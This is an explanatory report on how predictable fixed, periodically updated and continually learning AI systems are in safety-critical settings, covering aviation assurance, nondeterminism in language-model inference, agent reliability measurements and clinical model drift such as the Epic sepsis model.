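# Predictability and adaptivity of learned systems in safety-critical use

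## What separates a fixed learned system from one that keeps learning?

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from data. To build one that can tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, its makers collect many pictures of both, label them, and let a training program find a rule that fits, rather than writing the rules themselves. Such systems now help to fly aircraft and drive cars, flag hospital patients who may be getting worse, and propose names for faces in police photographs. A mistake in any of these uses can injure someone or get the wrong person jailed, so the people who build, buy and regulate the systems want to know in advance how they will behave.

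Once training ends, the makers can freeze the system, so that what operates is exactly what they tested, or let it keep learning from new data during use. A frozen system goes out of date as roads, patients and crimes change. Continued learning may keep the system current, but after a while it will differ from the version they tested.

### Safety-critical systems

A system is safety-critical if its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. Examples include reactor shutdown systems, ventilators, anti-lock brakes and flight controls. None of them is perfectly safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how bad it is. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given setting, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below that level. The same aircraft can therefore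 face different limits in commercial and military service.

The limit can be very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Much of that record is due to written requirements. Engineers start with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and piece of software from them, and then test from the smallest part up to the whole aircraft. An inspector can trace a piece of conventional code to the requirement it serves.

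### Training in place of a specification

Learned behaviour breaks that chain. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large neural network has millions or billions of them. In supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, the training program runs the model on each example and uses a loss function to measure how far the output is from the label. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. The result is a long list of numbers that nobody wrote, and no single number represents a rule such as "stop for cyclists".

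The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap states that a designer therefore cannot derive requirements that describe the network's weights (its parameters), or show that those weights cover the requirement one level up. EASA (2026), the FAA's European counterpart, adds that nobody can separate a machine-learning model's behaviour from the data and the learning process behind it.

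The training examples take the place of the specification, and they are always incomplete because no team can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. The National Academies point out that safety between the known examples rests on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two examples should get a response between their labels. The committee describes a classifier for bears and dogs that failed in another way. It had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear, and test pictures with the same snowy bears would not have exposed the fault. Mathematical proof offers little help so far because existing methods cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so verification relies on testing.

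On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the committee counts a 5 percent error rate as excellent, but safety standards for critical subsystems call for failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because the first rate is per picture and the second, at least in aviation, is per flight hour, and one misread picture need not cause an accident. Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in units, and the committee considers it "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". It advises designing the rest of the system around components that will sometimes be wrong. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again.

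The committee's main finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and rarely meet. In the committee's judgement, the researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks. The engineers are sceptical of learned models, and some of their standards forbid certain uses.

### Three ways to run a learned system

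The simplest arrangement is a fixed model, whose parameters do not change while it is in use. For example, machine learning helped to produce the risk models for ACAS X, a set of rules for aircraft collision avoidance, but those models do not learn in flight. A periodic update replaces a fixed model with a retrained one after offline testing. A carmaker might record a year of driving, retrain the model on it, test the result and send the new version to its fleet. In-service learning changes a system's parameters or stored knowledge while it operates. A flight controller learns in service if it adjusts its parameters to compensate for a damaged wing. So does a software assistant that keeps notes on past jobs and consults them later, even if its language model is fixed.

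Whether a model is fixed depends on whether it keeps learning in use, not on how it originally learned. For example, a flight controller that learned by trial and error over millions of simulated flights is a fixed model if its makers freeze it before its first real flight.

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which changes during operation. It avoided the more usual terms, offline and online learning, because readers might take them to refer to the internet. A system that is updated periodically still counts as learned AI. Its designer may record data in service, train on it and deploy a new version, provided that each version goes through safety assurance first. Learning AI produces new versions during operation, and nobody can qualify each of them, so the assurance has to address the learning itself.

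Approving a learning process takes much more evidence than approving a fixed model, because the assessor must consider every function the process might produce rather than just one. That includes functions learned from data that are wrong or that somebody has planted. The FAA mentions constant performance monitoring and repeated certification as possible answers, but in 2024 it gave the problem a low priority and expected it to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. The industry's joint aviation standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), was still in draft in August 2025. Its first version will cover only frozen models from supervised learning, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet.

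The FAA's criterion depends on whether someone assesses each version before it goes into use, so the distinction holds even for a maker who retrains every night, which is close to in-service learning. If a proper assessment takes a month, the maker cannot release updates nightly.

### Predictability, reliability, determinism and control

People often defend frozen systems by calling them predictable, and the word then has to cover several different things.

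Determinism is the narrowest of these properties. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. *Determinism in Autonomy for Applications in the National Airspace System (NAS)* distinguishes an ideal form, in which exactly the same inputs and starting conditions give exactly the same outputs, from a functional form, in which the inputs need only be the same as far as an observer can measure. The difference matters for systems that use cameras, because two frames that look identical to a pilot differ in thousands of pixels, and a network that is deterministic in the ideal sense may classify them differently.

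In-service learning makes outputs even harder to repeat. BSI, the British standards body, notes in a draft definition that a learning mechanism can cause the same input to give a different output later. Freezing the parameters does not guarantee repeatable outputs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models the same tasks five times each, with deliberate randomness switched off wherever the provider allowed it, and success still varied from run to run. Known causes include numerical rounding and server load.

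Reliability is how often a system does what it should under the conditions of use. This rate doesn't show which cases will go wrong. Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do, including when it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly than usual, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they measure predictability by whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, the models they evaluated became much more accurate, but their combined score on consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little.

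Designers of real-time systems have long worked to make timing predictable, for example by ensuring that a brake command arrives within ten milliseconds. Learned components add uncertainty about the content of the output, which can arrive on time and still be wrong. Baruah, Burns and Griffin (2022) observe in *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems* that it is often hard to estimate beforehand how accurate such a component's next output will be.

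Controllability is whether people can stop, overrule or correct a system in time. Freezing a system gives the designer control over what it contains, but does not give the operator a way to stop it. Conversely, a pilot may be able to switch off a learning controller at any moment, even though the designer no longer controls what it contains. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the list of things to measure when a system acts on its surroundings or retains memory. Control also depends on predictability, because a supervisor who cannot tell when a system will fail must either watch it constantly or step in too late.

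### Predicting where a system will be right

A more reliable system can be less predictable. Suppose two driverless cars each make 100 trips, half of them in fog. The first car completes all 50 clear trips and fails on all 50 foggy ones. The second completes 90 trips, and its ten failures are unrelated to fog, traffic or anything else its owner could check before setting off. The second car is far more reliable, but the first is perfectly predictable, so its owner can avoid every failure by not using it in fog. A third car that never completes a trip is just as predictable but useless.

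Which of the first two cars is better depends on how much harm a failure does. The first car, used only in clear weather, completes 50 trips. The second completes 90 and fails on ten. The first car is better if a failure does more than four times as much harm as a completed trip does good. The second is therefore better if a failure means a late arrival, but not if it means a collision.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts this idea into mathematics. Alongside the base system, which does the job, the paper places a second predictor, which estimates whether the base system's result will be valid, that is, correct, safe or good by some other measure. For a system without memory, its unpredictability is

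Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the case, s the system and u the user. V is the validity of the result, p̂ is the predictor's forecast of it, and v is the actual outcome. S is a penalty for bad forecasts, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). F is the family of predictors that are practical to use. Q is the average penalty for the best predictor in F.

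A predictor that uses the weather has a penalty of zero for the first car. For the second, its best forecast is a 90 percent chance of success every time, which gives an average penalty of 0.09. The penalty for the third car is also zero, so *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* does not recommend minimising Q alone. One has to weigh it against expected validity.

Because Q depends on F, predictability depends partly on who is predicting. The paper describes six hypothetical cars, each with an average validity of 62.5 percent. One car's failures vary with how winding the road is and another's with the fog, so a simple formula with one variable predicts each of them well. Two more cars require both variables. No simple formula works for the last two, although a more complex predictor might find a pattern.

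A system's failures can be hard to predict even when its behaviour is simple. A classifier that labels every patient "healthy" is deterministic, frozen and easy to explain, but predicting which patients it will get wrong requires diagnosing them, which is the task the classifier was meant to do.

When a good predictor exists, the operator can work out a validity envelope, which is the largest set of conditions in which the system's expected validity stays above one chosen level and the predictor's error stays below another. Outside the envelope, the system hands over or stays off. In one experiment the paper reports, a small predictor examined data-formatting tasks before they went to four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model. By rejecting tasks with an estimated chance of success below 1 percent, it avoided 46 percent of the failures and lost only 1.5 percent of the correct answers.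 In a contest between artificial agents on simulated animal-cognition tests, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much harder to predict, so a user who values predictability could reasonably choose Juohmaru.

Unaided people are poor at predicting how language models will perform. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding that human forecasts of GPT-4's successes were only marginally better than chance. A system's own confidence can be used instead, but it may be badly calibrated and is available only once the system has run. *PredictaBoard* (2025) therefore scores each language model together with a separate predictor, so that developers can improve either one.

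The short formula above holds only for a system without memory, such as a fixed classifier. If the system learns in service, the forecast must account for its whole history of inputs and actions. The predictor will also have been trained on records of an earlier version of the system, so it must be retrained as new results come in.

### What freezing keeps and what it gives up

A fixed model does not change after testing, so the test evidence still applies to the model in use, and if it fails, investigators can run it again on the recorded input. But the evidence covers only the conditions of the test. Drift, a change in the data or in what the data mean, gradually makes those conditions less representative of actual use. The National Academies hold that any system in an open world, where new kinds of vehicle or disease appear even within its intended domain, needs an outer loop in which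 people detect the novelty, collect data on it and retrain the system.

In-service learning shortens that loop to almost nothing, leaving almost no time to check the result. The FAA warns that a learning system may become less safe than when it started if it learns something inaccurate or something that does not generalise.

Periodic updates give a system some of the predictability of a fixed model and some of the adaptivity of one that keeps learning. But when conditions change, the old model stays in service until an updated one has been tested, and more thorough testing lengthens this delay.

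## Why can a model that never changes still surprise its operators?

A fixed model computes the same function throughout its service, but its makers have seen the function's output only for the inputs they tried, and in use it will receive others. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, even though its parameters have not changed.

### Inputs unlike the training data

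Training fits a model to its examples but does not directly constrain its behavior on inputs far from them. The National Academies describe a drone controller that learned to race by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the track changed slightly, human champions easily outperformed the controller because what it had learned did not carry over. The committee mentions similar results in car-racing games. Anyone who had seen only the first race, including the winning margin, would have wrongly expected the controller to win on the changed track.

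An ordinary classifier also has no way to reject an unfamiliar input. It converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 100 percent over the labels it was trained on, so a network trained only on cars and lorries will label a tram as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence.

### Small changes to the input

The smoothness assumption, that similar inputs get similar responses, can fail even close to a training example. A simple classifier might multiply each number in a picture by a weight and add up the results. If every number changes by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so changes too small to see may together flip the label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all equal in size,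 they typically move the total about 390 times less. Deep networks are more complex, but many respond to small changes in much the same way. A network can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail on a deliberately altered image.

For language models, the small change is often in the wording. Much of the evidence comes from AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser and colleagues gave their agents five reworded versions of each task. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. According to the detailed scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents kept between 76 and 96 percent of their original accuracy after rewording. Most of them handled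 broken tools better than reworded tasks. Rewording did more damage on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can start a different web search, than on τ-bench, where there are only a few valid actions to choose from.

Changes in appearance can also affect a model's performance. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer, making cosmetic changes to the desktop that were irrelevant to the tasks. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three attempts fell from 61 to 56 percent. For GPT-5 it fell from 45 to 42 percent, which could be chance, and for Kimi 2.5 it barely changed.

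### Equal test scores, different models

Many different models can fit the same training data and get the same test score, and so satisfy everything the developers asked for. The training program returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. Researchers call this underspecification. In the previous section's example of bears in snow, a network that recognises fur and one that recognises snow could get the same score on a test full of snowy bears.

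D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* how often this happens in practice. They trained the same kind of model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the starting values of the parameters. They then compared the models on an ordinary test and on stress tests, which imitate conditions the models might meet in use. For example, models that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had similar scores on the ordinary test, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

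A hospital with that camera could not have used the ordinary test to choose the best model. Freezing the model would not have helped either, because that only preserves whichever model the random seed produced. Stress tests help, but only with conditions that someone thought to include.

### The same question, a different answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "left" has a probability of 60 percent and "right" has 40 percent, some runs will produce "left" and others "right", even though the model has not changed. Programs that draft police reports from recordings use this kind of model.

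Users can often turn the randomness off. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours likely tokens, and at a temperature of zero the program always takes the most probable one. Even then, the output often varies between runs on the same input.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server that runs a language model processes requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up long sums. One user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally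 probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from that token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect in September 2025. The company asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building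 the same method into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

The difference did no harm here, because Queens is in New York City. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found larger effects on long chains of reasoning. They ran models without random sampling on 12 set-ups that differed in processor type, processor count and batch size. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. For a model of similar size that does not reason at length, the standard deviation was less than 2 points. Longer reasoning has more places where the text can diverge, and the two most probable tokens are often nearly tied. The variation disappeared on this test when the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

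Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the way parallel threads run on the processor. Thinking Machines Lab argues instead that the varying load must be the cause, because a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same results. In the previous section's terms, such a server is deterministic in the ideal sense but not in the functional sense, because no user can observe the other users' requests. If the company is right, a car that runs a single model on its own computer, always with the same batch size, should not have this problem.

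Repeatable arithmetic makes failures easier to investigate, but it does not make an agent reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both sampling and batch effects from three agents built on open models. Two became more consistent and one became less consistent. OpenCUA, one of the two that improved, succeeded in 26 percent of single runs but still solved only 18 percent of tasks in all three runs. Small differences in how the desktop responds can still lead an agent to take different actions.

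Unclear instructions are another cause. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45 to 58 percent. Some seemingly erratic behaviour therefore comes from an agent choosing between reasonable readings of a vague request.

### Ten successes in a row

If an agent succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent.

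Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some tasks are harder for an agent than others. The three imaginary agents below all have an average success rate of 90 percent.

| Success rate by task | Same task, ten times in a row | Ten different tasks, picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 35% | 35% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 55% | 35% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 35% |

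The more failures concentrate on particular tasks, the more likely an agent is to solve a task again after solving it once. This doesn't improve a user's chance of getting ten different tasks done, unless those tasks share a cause of failure, such as a website that is down for the day. In that case, the agent completes all ten more than 35 percent of the time, but days on which almost everything fails are also more common.

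Measured agents fall between these extremes. The GPT-5 agent of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues succeeded in 57.6 percent of single runs. If runs were independent, it would have succeeded three times out of three on 19 percent of tasks, but it did so on 45 percent. Over ten runs, it solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once and about 36 percent every time, so the outcome varied between runs for roughly four tasks in ten.

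An average can hide this variation. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times on 32 scenarios, and the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet the agent passed only 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Failures can also persist across attempts. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task in one category right on all three attempts.

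Having a second copy of a system check the first is a common safety measure, but it is less effective when failures are concentrated. If two copies each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 1 percent of the time. If they fail on the same tasks, both fail 10 percent of the time, and the second copy adds no protection.

Dependence works differently within one long task, where each step builds on the last. If every step succeeds with probability p and no error can be repaired, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. At 99 percent per step, that chance falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9 percent it takes 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows a much longer task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models a list of words with a number for each, naming one word per turn, and asking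 for a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step of this very simple task, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of still being right after 15 turns.

The accuracy of each step had fallen as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes, and found that the models made more errors when the record was full of them. Making the models larger did not fix this. Models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

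Long tasks may be harder from the start. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gave two open reasoning models either a short or a long version of the same job and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on these steps was lower in the long version. The longer lists in the instructions seemed to be the largest single cause, and they accounted for about half of the effect on one model. An operator who multiplies success rates from short tests will therefore tend to overestimate how well an agent does on long jobs.

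The research organisation METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. If so, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon. METR's own measurements, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put that length at only a quarter to a sixth of the time horizon. Toby Ord, who had proposed the constant rate, concluded in 2026 that it probably does not hold and that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the data cannot establish whether the risk falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

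Repeated runs contain information that the curve lacks. Zhao cites a count of METR's data in which 83 percent of the sets of runs were unanimous, meaning that an agent either always or never solved the task. If the runs had been independent, about 60 percent of the sets would have been unanimous.

### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate these properties from average success. They ran each task five times and measured consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An early version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all have the same result. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported consistency of 30 to 75 percent based on that version. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents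 score between 0.55 and 0.87.

Consistency alone does not make an agent useful. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded on 16.7 percent of tasks but had the fifth-highest consistency score, because it failed so regularly. The most accurate agent succeeded on 80.0 percent. Between these two agents, the failure rate falls from 83 to 20 percent, a drop of about three quarters. The combined reliability score rises from 0.69 to 0.85, which cuts its distance from a perfect 1 by about half. This comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things and part of the reliability score was already near its ceiling. It does support the researchers' conclusion that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, though "barely any improvement", their description of the trend on GAIA, would be too strong for the results as a whole.

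Supporters of the newest models can reply that the problem is going away as models improve. A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and newer models are both more capable and better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Rabanser and colleagues accept that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and no agent has reached perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They confirm that calibration has clearly improved, especially in Anthropic's Claude models.

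Even a well-calibrated agent may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and states a confidence of 80 percent every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the operator find the failures. Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. Researchers measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate one scored 0.54. Discrimination has generally improved in recent models on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated and in some cases got worse.

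This is the weakest part of the reply, because to decide which outputs to check, an operator needs confidence estimates that separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. The agents reported their confidence in answer to a simple question after each task, so a separate predictor might do better.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because they have fewer ways to attempt a task. Later models look somewhat more consistent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. It took the first run as the recorded result and checked whether the other four agreed with it.

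| Model | Passes in the first run | Of these, failed at least one other run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 (28%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 (58%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 (30%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 (49%) |

In total, 68 of the 180 passes, or 38 percent, were followed by at least one failure in four further runs. Even an agent with a 90 percent chance of success on every task would have a rate of 34 percent, so this result is less alarming than it looks. But it also means that a single pass on a benchmark is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

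Both newer versions passed more tasks and varied less than the ones they replaced, although the samples are too small to be sure. (A new version can also break things that used to work, which is a separate problem.) On a second benchmark, of professional tasks, Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5. The measurement is also unstable. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on that benchmark with the same settings. Its results varied on 25 percent of tasks in one campaign and 46 percent in the other, which used a subset of the same tasks.

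Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect each tenfold reduction in agents' failures to be as hard as the one before. They therefore doubt that the trend they measured will continue in a straight line, which would make agents fully reliable in about three years. For agents that act alone where mistakes are serious, they would want a success rate between 99.9 and 99.999 percent before they stopped worrying about which attempts fail. Even at 99.9 percent, an agent has only a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a mistake, if failures are independent.

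## What is lost when a model is frozen and the world changes?

A fixed model can become less accurate when patients, equipment or treatments change. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from medicine, because hospitals keep records for years and usually learn their patients' outcomes.

### Changes in inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

A hospital might use a model to estimate a patient's risk of a dangerous infection from age, temperature and a few blood tests. If the hospital opens a ward for elderly people, the model's inputs change, which statisticians call covariate shift. The estimates stay correct if the model learned the right risk for every age, but they may become wrong if its training data contained few elderly patients.

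The frequency of the outcome can also change, for example when a vaccine makes the infection rarer. If infected patients look the same as before, the model still ranks patients equally well, but its probabilities are too high and a larger share of its alerts are false. Suppose it raises an alert for 60 percent of infected patients and 10 percent of the others. If the share of patients with the infection falls from 7 percent to 2 percent, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 31 percent to 11 percent.

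In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. For example, if doctors start treating everyone who arrives with a high temperature, these patients will be at lower risk than patients in the training data with the same age, temperature and test results, and the inputs won't show the change.

The joint distribution of the inputs x and the outcome y is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and the model estimates P(y | x). Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x), while concept drift changes P(y | x). If the outcome becomes rarer but P(x | y) stays the same, Bayes' theorem implies that P(y | x) falls for every patient, so the model's probabilities need correcting but its ranking of patients does not.

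One event can cause several of these changes. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care organisation, that used 48 inputs to predict which chronic patients would need hospital care within a year. In March 2023 the laboratory switched to a new kit for measuring lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the blood. The new kit changed the readings even though the patients had not changed, so a given reading no longer meant the same thing. Clalit's monitoring detected the shift in mid-2023. The enzyme had too little weight in the model for this to matter much, but the same change in a more important input could have altered the predictions.

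### The Epic Sepsis Model

Drift probably had little to do with the best-known disappointment in clinical prediction, the Epic sepsis model, though people often cite the model as an example of drift. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018. It scores every patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Version 1 was a regression formula with fixed coefficients.

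In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. The model's discrimination, its ability to rank stays with sepsis above the rest, was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, only 7 percent of the sepsis cases.

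Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model had also been on the market for at most a year when the test period began, so its poor performance at the new site had been present from the start, and a local test before its introduction could have shown this. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a later comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

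The arrival of COVID-19 is a more likely example of drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients in the later week, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The inputs had clearly changed, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But the study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

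Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own records before use. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while version 1 ran silently in the background (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Discrimination was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients with an alert developed sepsis, about twice the share for version 1. That threshold was 14 at one system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting might miss many cases or get too many alerts.

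False alarms are still a problem. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another validation of version 2, reported discrimination of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once but 0.62 when every score counted separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

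Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the local adjustment at once between versions 1 and 2, so the improvement doesn't show what is lost by freezing a model. Version 1's performance shows no obvious decline. Its worst result in data from 2023 to 2025 was 0.65, against 0.63 at Michigan in 2018 and 2019, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

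### Clinical models over several years

Researchers can isolate the effect of time by training a model on old records and running it through later ones as if it were in use. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, using about 409,000 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. On each child's arrival, their model estimated the probability of admission. The sum of these probabilities forecasts how many beds the hospital will need that day.

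One copy of the model was frozen after its first year of data, and others were retrained at intervals from a week to three years. The frozen copy's discrimination fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its average error in the daily number of beds rose from 2.7 to 10.6, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. Most of the decline in performance came after COVID-19 spread in Western Australia in early 2022, when the frozen model began to predict too few admissions.

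Discrimination does not reflect this kind of error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a model halves every patient's probability, the ranking stays the same but the bed forecast is half what it should be. Calibration therefore often worsens before discrimination does. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a similar model for six years. The frozen model's discrimination was higher in later years than in training (0.875 against 0.860), but its bed forecasts got worse.

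More frequent retraining reduced errors in Perth, but with diminishing returns. Over the five years, the average error was 2.6 beds with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 with none. The difference between weekly and monthly could be due to chance. In the six-year simulation, quarterly retraining was no better than half-yearly. Each retraining in Perth would take about five minutes on the hospital's research computer, so for a safety-critical model, most of the work of frequent updates would be testing them.

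In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days. They ran the models on nearly 1.6 million operations from the next ten years, and all three became less accurate and less well calibrated. When they repeated the test with a program that detected and corrected miscalibration in the models' probabilities, the death and pneumonia models stayed well calibrated but did not regain their accuracy. The readmission model recovered on both measures but identified a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start.

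These corrections adjusted the outputs without changing the underlying models, so full retraining might have done more. They also targeted the average patient. The pneumonia model had lost more accuracy for Black patients than for White patients, and updating it helped both groups but did not close the gap.

Full retraining can do harm when recent data are scarce. Ma, Jia and Zhang found in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* that shifting all risk estimates up or down by the same amount was more reliable than refitting the whole score to a few new outcomes. A shift involves estimating only one number from the data, so chance affects it less.

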